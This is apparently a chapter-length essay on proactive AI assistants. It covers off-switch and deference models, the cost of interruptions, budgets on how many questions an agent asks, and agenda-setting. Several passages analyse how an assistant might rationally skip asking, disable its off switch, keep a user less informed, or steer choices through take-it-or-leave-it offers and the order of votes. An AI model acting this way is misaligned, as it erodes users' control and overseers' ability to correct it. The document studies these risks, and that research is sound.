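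Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's incentive to wait for a human's decision grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the human's answers follow the real value of the action. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants just to keep it deferential, because it then chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions.

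Even a very small chance that a user's answer will mislead an assistant can make acting without asking the better choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers Rob, an assistant that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Rob treats all values from −10 to 90 as equally likely for what the booking is worth to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answers are always right, asking is worth 40.5. If the chance that her answer misleads Rob exceeds about 1.2%, asking is worth less than 40. This could happen if Rob mishears a word, or if Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

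*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from what the person communicates. When the person is not fully rational, the robot must be somewhat uncertain about those preferences to leave its off-switch alone, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

Neth also distinguishes learning the user's answer from deferring to it, because an assistant can have reason to ask for an opinion without having reason to follow it. Rob would never be worse off for hearing Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked, but at a 2% error rate it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring would bind Rob to her answer, and at that error rate it is worth slightly less than 40.

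*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what a careless user would gain by letting a good assistant overrule them. It models a robot that receives orders from an imperfect human, infers what the human really wants, and may disobey. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward this robot earns over one that follows every order, so it measures what the user loses over many rounds by withholding authority. With a correct model of the human, the best such robot never does worse than the obedient one, and its eventual advantage is larger the more irrational the human is.

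The advantage depends on that model being correct. In the same study, a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than the obedient robot. An assistant that doesn't know the freelancer and the editor are old friends would read a refusal to send the reminder as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient instead. Milli and colleagues would like robots eventually to judge when to obey, but for now they want approximate models to err towards obedience.

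Neth further objects that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs, which are presumably as hard to specify correctly as human preferences. This undercuts the off-switch game's appeal to designers, who seemed not to need to specify those preferences correctly because the robot would defer whatever it believed. The objection is a good argument for the safety proposal's cruder method, which removes the option of acting and so does not rely on the assistant's incentive to ask. In the reminder example with the better odds, that method leaves the freelancer 0.2 worse off.

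### When the assistant knows more than the user

These calculations assume that the user has the information the assistant lacks. But a proactive assistant often has information the user lacks, which may be why it spoke up. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a case where the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. It assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that asking carries no penalty.

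In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is "legacy" code, written for 1.0, or "modern" code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
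|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and agrees. The average over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the user answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, higher than under any other arrangement. The best policy can therefore require the assistant to act without asking in some cases, even when the user is rational and shares its interests.

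The user refuses on version 1.0 because they don't know which code the assistant has. If the assistant could tell them, they would approve in just the two good cases, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. Without that communication, requiring the assistant to always ask lowers the average in this game by 0.75 a round.

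Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant defers less often when the user knows somewhat more, or when the assistant can send one more kind of message. The extra information lets the two divide decisions better, which sometimes means the assistant acts alone. It never lowers their joint payoff if both play optimally, but it can if the user ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies. An assistant with such a user could have a reason to keep the user less informed, even though its goals match the user's.

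*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds to these results by ranking deference to the human strictly above success at the task, so that no gain on the task can justify acting alone. The assistant therefore waits in cases where an ordinary maximiser would act.

But waiting does not help if the user learns nothing from it. In a later model, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot can tell from its sensors whether the shelf is sound, but the human operator can't tell by looking. A fast retrieval is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. The expected value is +49, so an operator who treats the robot's question as routine will say yes. Asking carries a penalty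 of 100, so a robot that expects a yes goes ahead without asking, even when its sensors show that the shelf will collapse.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the question itself serves as a warning, and the operator stops the retrieval. Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, or scarce enough to carry information. The safety proposal instead makes the assistant ask every time. On Tong's figures, a robot that asked before every retrieval and always got a yes would average 49 − 100 = −51, which is worse than never asking. If it asked every time and also reported what its sensors had found, the average would be 0.7 × 430 − 100 = 201. Asking only when the shelf is bad would yield 271. If every action needs approval, the wording of the request therefore has to convey the warning that asking alone would otherwise convey.

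### Whose values and whose estimates

All of these models contain a number for how much an outcome is worth to the user. LookOut's designers supplied default values, and users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Fu and colleagues let whoever runs the system set the penalties for a false alarm and for missed help. Their test used a majority vote of three language models to judge whether users wanted help, and the vote matched the consensus of human volunteers on 89% of a sample of events.

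The off-switch models also assume that the assistant has no interests apart from the user's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the economics of employment, where the worker's interests differ from the company's from the start. The developer of a commercial assistant may gain from purchases or frequent use, but the calculations above don't include that gain. They also leave out the newspaper, which has to pay the invoice. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so an assistant that maximises it by acting alone may not do what the human would want.

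In these games, the human's answer is also the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable its off switch, consult those sources and decide for itself. An assistant that can read ten years of the freelancer's letters to his editors has such a source.

Small changes to the values can greatly change how often the assistant speaks. In the invoice example, an unwanted question scored 0.8. A developer who thinks that such a question hardly bothers anyone might enter 0.95. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05p and beats silence from p = 0.09 upwards, instead of from 0.29. The freelancer would get questions about invoices that he had only a one-in-ten chance of wanting. The threshold for sending would barely move, from 0.89 to 0.90. A rule that reserves the final decision for him removes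 the threshold for sending, but the threshold for asking still depends on the developer's values and the assistant's estimates.

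## What interruptions and unrequested offers cost the user

Suppose the freelancer is halfway through a difficult paragraph when his assistant asks whether to send the March invoice. He can still decline to send it, but only after he has stopped writing to read the question. Because an interruption takes the user's attention before the user can say no, initiative always carries some authority over attention, even if the user keeps every other decision.

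On the ten-level scale of automation, this assistant works at level 5 when it sends the invoice, because it waits for the freelancer's approval. It works at level 7 when it interrupts him, because it acts without asking and he finds out only once he has been interrupted. How much the interruption disrupts him varies from minute to minute with what he is doing, and its benefit depends on how long the matter can wait.

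### The alerting rule

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) gives a rule that compares two expected costs to decide when a computer should tell its user about a new email.

The expected cost of alerting weights the cost of an interruption in each state the user might be in, such as writing or browsing, by the probability of that state. The expected cost of delay works in a similar way. Each kind of message loses the user a certain amount for every hour it goes unread, and the computer weights those amounts by how likely the message is to be of each kind. An alert is worth the delay it saves, compared with leaving the user to find the message. Its net value is that saving minus the cost of alerting:

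net value = hours saved × Σ p(kind) × loss per hour − Σ p(state) × cost of interruption

Suppose the newspaper's accounts department has emailed the freelancer. There is an 80% chance that he is writing, in which case an alert costs him £6 in lost concentration, and a 20% chance that he is browsing, in which case it costs £1. There is a 25% chance that the email is urgent, in which case each hour of delay costs him £9, and a 75% chance that it is routine, in which case each hour costs £1. If nothing disturbs him, he will check his mail in an hour.

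- Expected cost of alerting: 0.8 × £6 + 0.2 × £1 = £5
- Expected cost of delay: 0.25 × £9 + 0.75 × £1 = £3 an hour
- Net value of alerting him now: 1 × £3 − £5 = −£2

The assistant should stay quiet. But if the user were not going to check his mail for two hours, an alert would save £6, for a net value of £1, so the assistant should speak.

But a positive net value shows only that an alert now is better than no alert at all. Suppose that in the two-hour case he will take a break in 30 minutes, when an alert would cost him only £1.50. Telling him now gets the email to him half an hour sooner, which is worth £1.50, but costs £3.50 more in lost concentration, so the assistant should wait. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer measure the delay up to when the user is next likely to be free.

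Bundling messages can also justify an interruption. If the freelancer has three emails, each worth £2 to hear about now, none justifies a £5 interruption on its own. One alert about all three might cost £5.50, because there is more to read, but it would still be worth sending because the emails are worth £6 together. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values can overstate the benefit, since several messages in a row often concern the same matter.

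Their model estimated what the user was doing from the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, the program in use, and mouse and keyboard activity. It also used sound from the user's office for clues to whether a conversation was going on. It tried to distinguish states such as meetings, private time and family matters. To interrupt less, an assistant therefore has to observe more, so the user gives up some privacy in exchange for good timing.

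### Lost time and added stress

Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found in their 2004 paper *If Not Now, When?* that the timing of an interruption can change how people judge a system, even when the content stays the same. Participants edited documents, summarised material and searched the web. The researchers divided each task into steps, used the steps to predict when mental load would be low or high, and interrupted people at the predicted best moments, the predicted worst moments or random ones. People interrupted at the predicted best moments felt less annoyed and frustrated, and thought the system showed more respect for their work.

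In a 2007 study of ordinary office work, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged activity on 27 people's computers for two weeks to record what happened after email and instant-message alerts. When an alert drew people away from a task, they spent nearly 10 minutes on average on the switch, then another 10 to 15 minutes before they got back to focused work on the original task. People took more than two hours to resume 27% of the tasks they suspended.

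Those figures need some care when applied to a proactive assistant. They count only alerts that people responded to, and the first 10 minutes included some useful work, such as answering a colleague. A question that needs only a yes or no should take less time. But the second period, in which people drifted through other windows before returning, depends little on how long the answer took. If the freelancer approves the invoice in five seconds and then reads the news for 15 minutes, a log of the assistant's own activity would record only the five seconds.

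In a 2008 experiment, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of emails in a simulated office, and interrupted some of them with questions by phone and instant message. People who worked undisturbed took about 23 minutes. Those who were interrupted took between 20 and 21 minutes, excluding the time spent on the interruptions, and their work was no worse. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the questions were about the task or something else.

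The office workers could turn to anything else on their computers, while the people in the experiment had one task and an experimenter waiting. This may explain why only the people in the experiment sped up. Even so, a developer who recorded only speed and quality in that experiment would wrongly conclude that the interruptions had helped.

### Who chooses the moment

In 2002 Daniel McFarlane compared four ways of coordinating interruptions, which differ in who controls the timing. The table applies them to the unbilled article.

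| Method | Who chooses the moment | The unbilled article |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The assistant | The question appears as soon as the assistant finds the gap. |
| Negotiated | The user, after a signal | A dot appears on an icon, and the freelancer opens it when he likes. |
| Mediated | A program that estimates when the user is free | The question waits until the program detects that he has stopped typing. |
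| Scheduled | The user, in advance | All such questions arrive at four o'clock. |

McFarlane tested the methods by interrupting people with a matching task while they played a simple computer game. Players who could negotiate when to switch did well overall, but sometimes left the matching task too long. Those who had to switch immediately handled it promptly but made more mistakes and did worse overall.

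Negotiation doesn't give the user full control, because the dot on the icon is itself a small interruption. Scheduling comes closest to full control, because the freelancer agrees to the interruption before it happens. It works for an invoice that can wait until four o'clock, but not for a warning that the newspaper closes its books at three. A scheduled assistant therefore needs an exception for urgent matters, and the assistant then decides what counts as urgent.

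A user can also set the conditions for an interruption rather than a fixed time. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave sliding-block puzzles to 66 people in three groups of 22. The first group could press a button for help. The second chose beforehand how many seconds of inactivity would trigger help and how many moves the software would then make. The third got no help. Each player started a puzzle with $3, lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the software made, and earned a bonus based on what was left.

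All three groups got about equally far through the puzzles. Players with help wasted fewer moves, but the timer group finished with less money than the group without help. The timer group rated the help 5.0 for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and the button group rated it 4.1. That difference was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often players had used help or how far they had got, so the evidence that players preferred the timer is tentative.

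The timer moved the pieces rather than just offering help, with approval that the player had given in advance. Few players objected, and some who had the button wished the software would step in when they were stuck. In the group without help, 10 of the 12 players who planned their moves said they would want help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred that failed attempts trigger it, so no single default would have suited everyone. The help also came from a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, and an assistant working from ten years of someone's email cannot be that reliable.

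### Whether software can find the moment

Mediated interruption depends on software that can recognise a good moment to interrupt. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this with real group chats. In the study, 89 people held 35 typed conversations about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as the price of a hotel. For each message, group members marked the ideal point to insert it and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that it should not appear.

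The content of each message was fixed, so the models only had to choose when to send it. When 15 models in various configurations received the conversation one turn at a time, they chose a point that some participant considered ideal for 19.0% of messages. With the full transcript, the figure was 57.8%. The main error was sending messages too early. In the turn-by-turn condition, 46.4% of the models' choices came before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended.

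People who had not taken part in the conversations did somewhat better than the models under the same live conditions. They hit an ideal point 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time. The task is hard without seeing what comes next, and the participants had marked their preferences in hindsight, but showing the models the next five turns raised their score only to 22.4%.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they spoke early. Of the justifications that Wang and colleagues classified, 92.8% were based on the message's relevance to the current turn, and 0.14% included any consideration of waiting. The alerting rule has the same flaw if it compares speaking now only with never speaking. A remark about hotel prices becomes relevant when someone mentions the trip, but the group may not want it until they have agreed on a city.

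Members of a group all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, though 77% had at least one turn that everyone would have accepted. An assistant for one person avoids such disagreement but gets fewer clues, since a freelancer working alone does not announce what he is about to do next.

The program that watches for a good moment also has to run all day. One published desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds by default, so a language model reads the user's recent activity 240 times an hour and usually takes no action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, replaced the language model in this step with a much smaller model that represents activity as a network linking events to the files, programs and web pages they involve. If the user edits the same script three times, the network links all three edits to one file, so the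 model doesn't have to infer the connection from a written log.

The small model took about 11 milliseconds per event. It scored 0.738 at identifying moments that called for help, while the best language model in the comparison scored 0.668. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen moment that needs help above one that does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison shows that the system that decides when to interrupt need not be the one that writes the suggestion. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the largest models would do.

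A score of 0.738 is still modest, and the small model scored only 0.639 at recognising moments when the user would reject any suggestion. Its training labels came from whether a suggestion existed or a person had accepted it, and nobody had measured how much the interruption disrupted the user. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the constant monitoring can stay on the user's machine, but the activity history still goes to a language model whenever the small model triggers a suggestion.

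*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of this research, describes a gap between two bodies of work. From 1999 to 2017, researchers carefully defined the cost of interruption, but the assistants they had could do little. Since 2024, developers have had capable assistants and have rediscovered parts of that cost, rarely citing the earlier work. An points out that health apps already learn when to intervene by randomising the timing of interventions and measuring a validated short-term outcome. A general assistant has no agreed outcome of that kind, so its developer has no standard measure of whether an interruption was worthwhile.

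### Limiting the number of questions

If an assistant can't reliably judge when to interrupt, a developer can limit how many times it can do so. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such interruption budgets with eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Other language models played the users and revealed their preferences only when asked.

The researchers charged each question between one and three units of attention. Every question costs one unit, with up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking:

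cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is the question's readability score out of 20 and v is its value out of 10. A clear and useful question with r = 18 and v = 9 has a burden of 1.2 units. The burden rises to 2.4 for a muddled question with r = 8 and v = 2 that the agent could have answered by looking at the order. A language model assigned the scores and agreed with human annotators on 90% of test comparisons.

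With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. Limiting them to one, two or three questions cut the attention cost by 73%, 52% or 36%, respectively. The agents still earned 86% to 94% of the task-completion reward they earned with unlimited questions.

The second range overstates how well the budgets did, because agents that asked nothing already earned most of that reward. A one-question budget kept only 49% of the extra reward that came from asking, a two-question budget 71% and a three-question budget 80%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a user would be better off with a budget than with an unlimited agent only if avoiding one unit of attention cost were worth more than about two points of reward on a 100-point scale.

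The hard limit made a difference, since a plain instruction to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. The choice of model also mattered. In one set of telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

Two human annotators also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value of the questions predicted their judgments but their length hardly did, so people seem to mind unnecessary questions more than long ones. Giving the agent a memory of the user's earlier answers and having it review each question before asking reduced attention cost by a further 13% at the same budget.

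A limit on questions protects the user's attention by moving some decisions to the assistant, which is awkward for a user who wants to keep every decision. When the agents ran out of questions, they carried on without an answer. If the freelancer's assistant had used its one question to ask about the invoice's due date, it would decide for itself whether to add the late fee.

Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the service's own rules required, so the budget can't remove compulsory approvals. But it can't reduce their number either, and frequent requests for approval can wear a user out. The agents asked their questions during tasks that the simulated users had started. An offer about something the user wasn't thinking of is likely to take more attention than a question about a refund the user has just requested.

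### Unrequested help as a threat

An unrequested offer can bother the user even when it is well timed. A colleague who offers to fix a presentation may mean well, but the offer can imply that the presentation needs fixing. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether people take offers from software the same way. They measured "self-threat", a sense of harm to one's positive view of oneself, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

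In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. They read that either ChatGPT or a colleague had helped them, with or without being asked. With ChatGPT, the average threat score was 2.37 for requested help and 2.70 for unrequested help. With the colleague, the scores were 1.83 and 2.83. Requested help was much less threatening from a colleague than from ChatGPT, but unrequested help was about equally threatening from either.

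The second experiment, with 571 participants, is more relevant to separating initiative from the decision. It compared three versions of an AI add-on for presentation software. In the first, the user asked for help. In the second, the add-on offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed. In the third, it told the user it had already produced a draft.

| | The user asks | The AI offers | The AI goes ahead |
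|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2.47 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Willingness to accept the help | 5.38 | 4.88 | 5.08 |
| Expected usefulness | 5.52 | 5.27 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help, and the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant. Harari and Amir had expected the offer to be less threatening because it left the user some control. They conclude that a confirmation step may not offset the effect of unrequested help. If so, the safety proposal protects the user from unwanted actions without making the assistant more welcome.

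The comparison is weaker evidence against the proposal than it seems, because both versions of the add-on leave the final decision with the user. The version that "goes ahead" only produces a draft, which the user can delete, and sends nothing to the client. The versions differ in whether the add-on prepares the work before or after asking. The offer also included an instruction to upload the data, while the finished draft required nothing from the user, so the extra work may have cancelled out what the offer gained by being polite. An add-on that emailed the presentation to the client unasked might have scored very differently.

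The effects were also small. The gap between asking and receiving an offer was about a third of a standard deviation, so many people in the "offer" group felt less threatened than many who had asked. Participants imagined a single event and reported what they thought they would do. They had no deadline, no presentation and no history with the add-on. Harari and Amir acknowledge these limits and say richer cues in a real interface, such as its timing and the user's past experience of it, might change the response.

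Harari and Amir's result is compatible with Oh and colleagues' finding that trust dropped after an intervention at the wrong depth. A person may trust an assistant less for sending the invoice without permission, but feel equally foolish about having forgotten it whether or not the assistant asked first.

### Trials of working assistants

Studies in which people use a proactive assistant for an hour or a fortnight have more favourable results, with some qualifications. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with a programming assistant that offered suggestions in a chat window without being asked and helped programmers work them into their code. They report significant benefits from adding the assistant, although its usefulness depended on details of the design. Programming suits this kind of help because the assistant can see the code it is commenting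 on, and the programmer can usually find out within minutes whether a suggestion works.

The effect of timing is clear when experimenters deliberately mistime offers of help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, asked 32 people general-knowledge questions while measuring their mouse movements and their skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal. A personalised model used these signals to guess when someone was struggling, and the system then offered a clarification that the person could accept or ignore. Each person also answered one block of questions in which the system reversed the model's guesses and another in which it offered help at random.

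| | Well timed | Random | Deliberately mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |

The number of offers did not differ significantly between the conditions, so people were responding to the timing of the help. They also rated the well-timed version as more benevolent and more dependable. These ratings fit poorly with the idea that unrequested help threatens people whatever its form, though trivia questions are a weak test of that idea because few people's self-respect depends on knowing the answers. The well-timed system still made about 14 offers in every 20 questions, and it needed a sensor on the user's skin.

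In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 15 people outline stories while suggestions appeared beside the text. Writers received about 16 suggestions in each 45-minute session. A machine drafted the suggestions, but a second participant watched the writer's screen and webcam, listened to the writer think aloud, and decided which ones to send or rewrite. The timing was therefore probably better than a fully automatic system could manage.

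After a suggestion, people wrote 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session, and eight of the 15 said the suggestions helped most when they were stuck. But there were no sessions without suggestions for comparison. If the hidden helper tended to step in when a writer had stalled, some of the increase would have happened anyway as the writer recovered.

Yin and colleagues also compared suggestions that supplied the next sentence, which the writer could insert with a click, to suggestions that asked where the plot might go. The questions gave writers a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership, but also increased mental effort and time pressure. Similarly, a freelancer who is asked "what do you want to do about the March article?" keeps more control than one who is given a finished invoice to approve, but has more to think about.

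The longest of these trials lasted two weeks. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an agent that messaged them every morning about their plans and every evening about how the day had gone. The students chose the times of the messages, so they had accepted the interruptions in advance. Eleven listed their tasks for the agent, ten took up at least some of its suggestions, and five sent it updates without being prompted.

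Eleven of the 12 students also refused advice at least once, and 109 of the 336 conversations ended with a message from the agent that the student never answered. Refusing took some effort because students often explained why. One told the agent not to "generalize productivity for me" after it suggested taking breaks. Ignoring the agent was easier but gave it no clear answer, and some students who didn't reply may have just been busy. The agent sometimes caused the resistance by replying before a student had finished, or by returning to its topic after a student had explained why the suggestion was impractical.

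The students chose the hour of the conversation but did not control its subject. In one version of the agent, the conversation's goal, such as mindfulness or exercise, changed from day to day, and the agent pressed that goal even on a student who was ill. Students refused in 3.7% of their turns with this version, against 1.2% with a version that kept to general planning, but they also complied more often (10.5% against 6.6%). A developer who counted only accepted suggestions would therefore have chosen the version that students refused about three times as often.

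## How choosing which matters to raise shapes the outcome

The graduate students who tried a daily planning agent chose what time it wrote to them, but the agent chose the subject. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. Whoever sets the agenda decides which matters and options come up, and in what order, and can change the outcome without taking away anyone's right to decide. An assistant with initiative has this influence from the start, because its user can accept or refuse only what it raises.

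### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far such influence can change a result. In their typical case, local officials (the "setter") propose a school budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending goes back to a level fixed by law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The officials want the largest budget they can get, know how people will vote, and are the only ones who can propose a budget.

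The model also fits a single user whose assistant gains when the user spends more. Suppose the freelancer would ideally spend £40 a month on software, and judges any other sum by how far it is from £40. He now spends nothing, so he will accept any package that costs less than £80, because its price is closer to £40 than zero is. An assistant that knows this offers him one at £79. He is right to approve it, since it suits him slightly better than having no software, but he pays nearly twice what he wanted.

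If he now spends s, and s is below £40, the limit is 40 + (40 − s), or 80 − s:

| He spends now | What the assistant can get him to approve |
|---|---|
| £0 | Anything under £80 |
| £20 | Anything under £60 |
| £40 | No increase |
| £50 | No increase, though he would welcome a cut |

In the last row, he would approve any cut that left him above £30. But Romer and Rosenthal's setter never proposes less than current spending, so he never gets to approve one.

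The worse off the user would be after rejecting a proposal, the more the setter can get them to accept. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters approve more money for the new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, even though in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for a new one that is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that every voter would prefer to cut. A freelancer whose laptop fails the day before a deadline is in the same position as those voters.

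The setter need not be greedy for this to happen. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the community. An assistant that overestimates how much software a writer needs would make the same offers as a greedy one.

The model also implies that requiring approval for every purchase can leave the user worse off. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters can be better off when the setter may impose some tax without asking them. If the freelancer lets his assistant spend £20 a month on software without approval, refusing its next proposal leaves him with £20 of software instead of none, and the most it can get him to accept falls from £80 to £60. With a standing allowance of £40, he gets what he wants and the assistant can't get him to approve more. (This assumes that the assistant spends the allowance on things he would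 have picked.) They make a similar argument against zero-base budgeting, in which a public programme starts from nothing at each review, because the threat of zero funding helps the agency that runs the programme if legislators can't bear to lose it.

The setter has power because there is no other offer. Suppose the freelancer can ask for alternatives. He turns down £79 and keeps asking for something cheaper, and the assistant offers packages at £60, £45, £40 and then £30. He goes back to £40, which no further offer can improve on. Likewise, when two candidates compete to offer a budget, Romer and Rosenthal's voters get the one the median voter wants most.

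Looking for alternatives takes effort, so in practice the user has some power and the assistant has the rest. Let c be the trouble of finding the £40 package, measured in pounds. The freelancer will put up with overspending by less than c to avoid that trouble, which gives

limit = 40 + the smaller of (40 − s) and c

If he spends nothing now and would pay £10 to avoid the bother of searching, the limit is £50 instead of £80. An assistant therefore has little influence over a user who can easily look elsewhere, but its influence grows as the user gets out of the habit of looking.

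Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of their model in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain sum each year without a vote. State law based that sum on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to the schools' current needs and was zero in many districts. Their model predicts that districts with a low 1916 base will approve larger budgets than otherwise similar districts, whereas the base should make no difference if competition determines budgets. They were still developing the test when they published.

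Their 1978 model covers a single vote and a setter who knows everyone's preferences. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, also considered uncertain turnout and setters who exploit a series of elections. Repetition matters for an assistant too, since it can ask again next week. Suppose the assistant thinks the freelancer's ideal is equally likely to be £30 or £40. He spends nothing now, so his limit is £60 or £80. With one chance, the assistant does best to offer just under £60, which he accepts either way. An offer just under £80 would succeed half the time and bring in about £40 on average. With two chances, it can try £80 first and fall back to £60, for an average of about £70. The second chance raises the average by about £10 a month, at the freelancer's expense. He can protect himself by refusing the first offer and waiting for a better one, but only if he knows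 that a second is coming.

### Choosing the order of votes

An assistant that serves a group can influence the group's decision even if it leaves no option out. Two scholars, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, saw this happen when their large flying club had to decide which aircraft to keep. As they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted. They also varied the agenda in laboratory experiments, and groups usually made the choice the agenda was designed to produce. They concluded that controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision within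 some range of circumstances, but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

In a simplified example, 40 of a club's 100 members want light aircraft, 35 want heavy aircraft and 25 want a mixture. Everyone who prefers light or heavy aircraft has the mixture as second choice, and those who prefer the mixture would rather have light aircraft than heavy. In a two-way vote, the mixture would beat light aircraft by 60 to 40 and heavy aircraft by 65 to 35.

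Suppose the first vote on the agenda is whether the club wants a mixed fleet or a single type. The 75 members whose favourite is a single type vote for that, which eliminates the mixture. Light aircraft then beat heavy by 65 to 35. If the first vote is instead whether the club wants any heavy aircraft, 60 members vote yes, and the mixture then beats the all-heavy fleet. Both agendas cover all three fleets, and members would probably find either one reasonable.

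The trick works only if members vote for whichever side contains their favourite. Those who want heavy aircraft could foresee that voting for a single type would lead to light aircraft, their last choice, and vote for the mixture at the start instead, which would then win by 60 to 40. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, describe a large body of theory in which an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial power when everyone votes sincerely and much less when everyone votes strategically. They object that this theory considers only one kind of agenda. When they allow every kind permitted by ordinary parliamentary practice, the setter's influence grows, even over strategic voters.

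Some groups have no option that can beat all the others. Suppose three partners in a small studio ask their shared assistant to help them choose one purchase:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Website | Camera | Course |
| Ben | Camera | Course | Website |
| Chloe | Course | Website | Camera |

Asha and Chloe prefer the website to the camera. Asha and Ben prefer the camera to the course. Ben and Chloe prefer the course to the website. Each option therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, always by two votes to one. This is a voting cycle, and the order of the votes determines what the studio buys:

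| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or course | Camera | Camera or website | Website |
| Website or camera | Website | Website or course | Course |
| Course or website | Course | Course or camera | Camera |

If the three partners vote sincerely, the option that enters the voting last wins. Each partner keeps a full vote, and the assistant only writes the meeting agenda.

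Strategic voting doesn't protect them here. In the first order, Ben sees that the website, his last choice, would beat the camera, so he votes for the course instead, and the course wins. But an assistant that wanted the website and expected strategic votes could put the course against the website first and the camera against the winner. Asha and Chloe would then vote for the website in the first round, because it can beat the camera and the course cannot.

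One person with settled preferences doesn't have this problem. If Ben were buying alone, he would choose the camera over every alternative, whatever order the assistant presented the comparisons in. Order can still affect a single user's choice if he must answer each proposal before seeing the next, as with the two software offers, or if he works out what he wants while answering. The assistant can also change the outcome by leaving the camera out.

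### Matters that never come up

A veto works only on proposals. The US president can veto a bill that Congress has passed, but can't make Congress pass one. Similarly, the freelancer can refuse an overpriced subscription that his assistant proposes, but his veto doesn't help with anything it never mentions, such as a photo library he still pays for but stopped using two years ago.

Matters that the assistant fails to raise are also hard to discover. They leave no entry in the message history, as a bad proposal and the user's refusal would, and the user has no particular reason to look for them.

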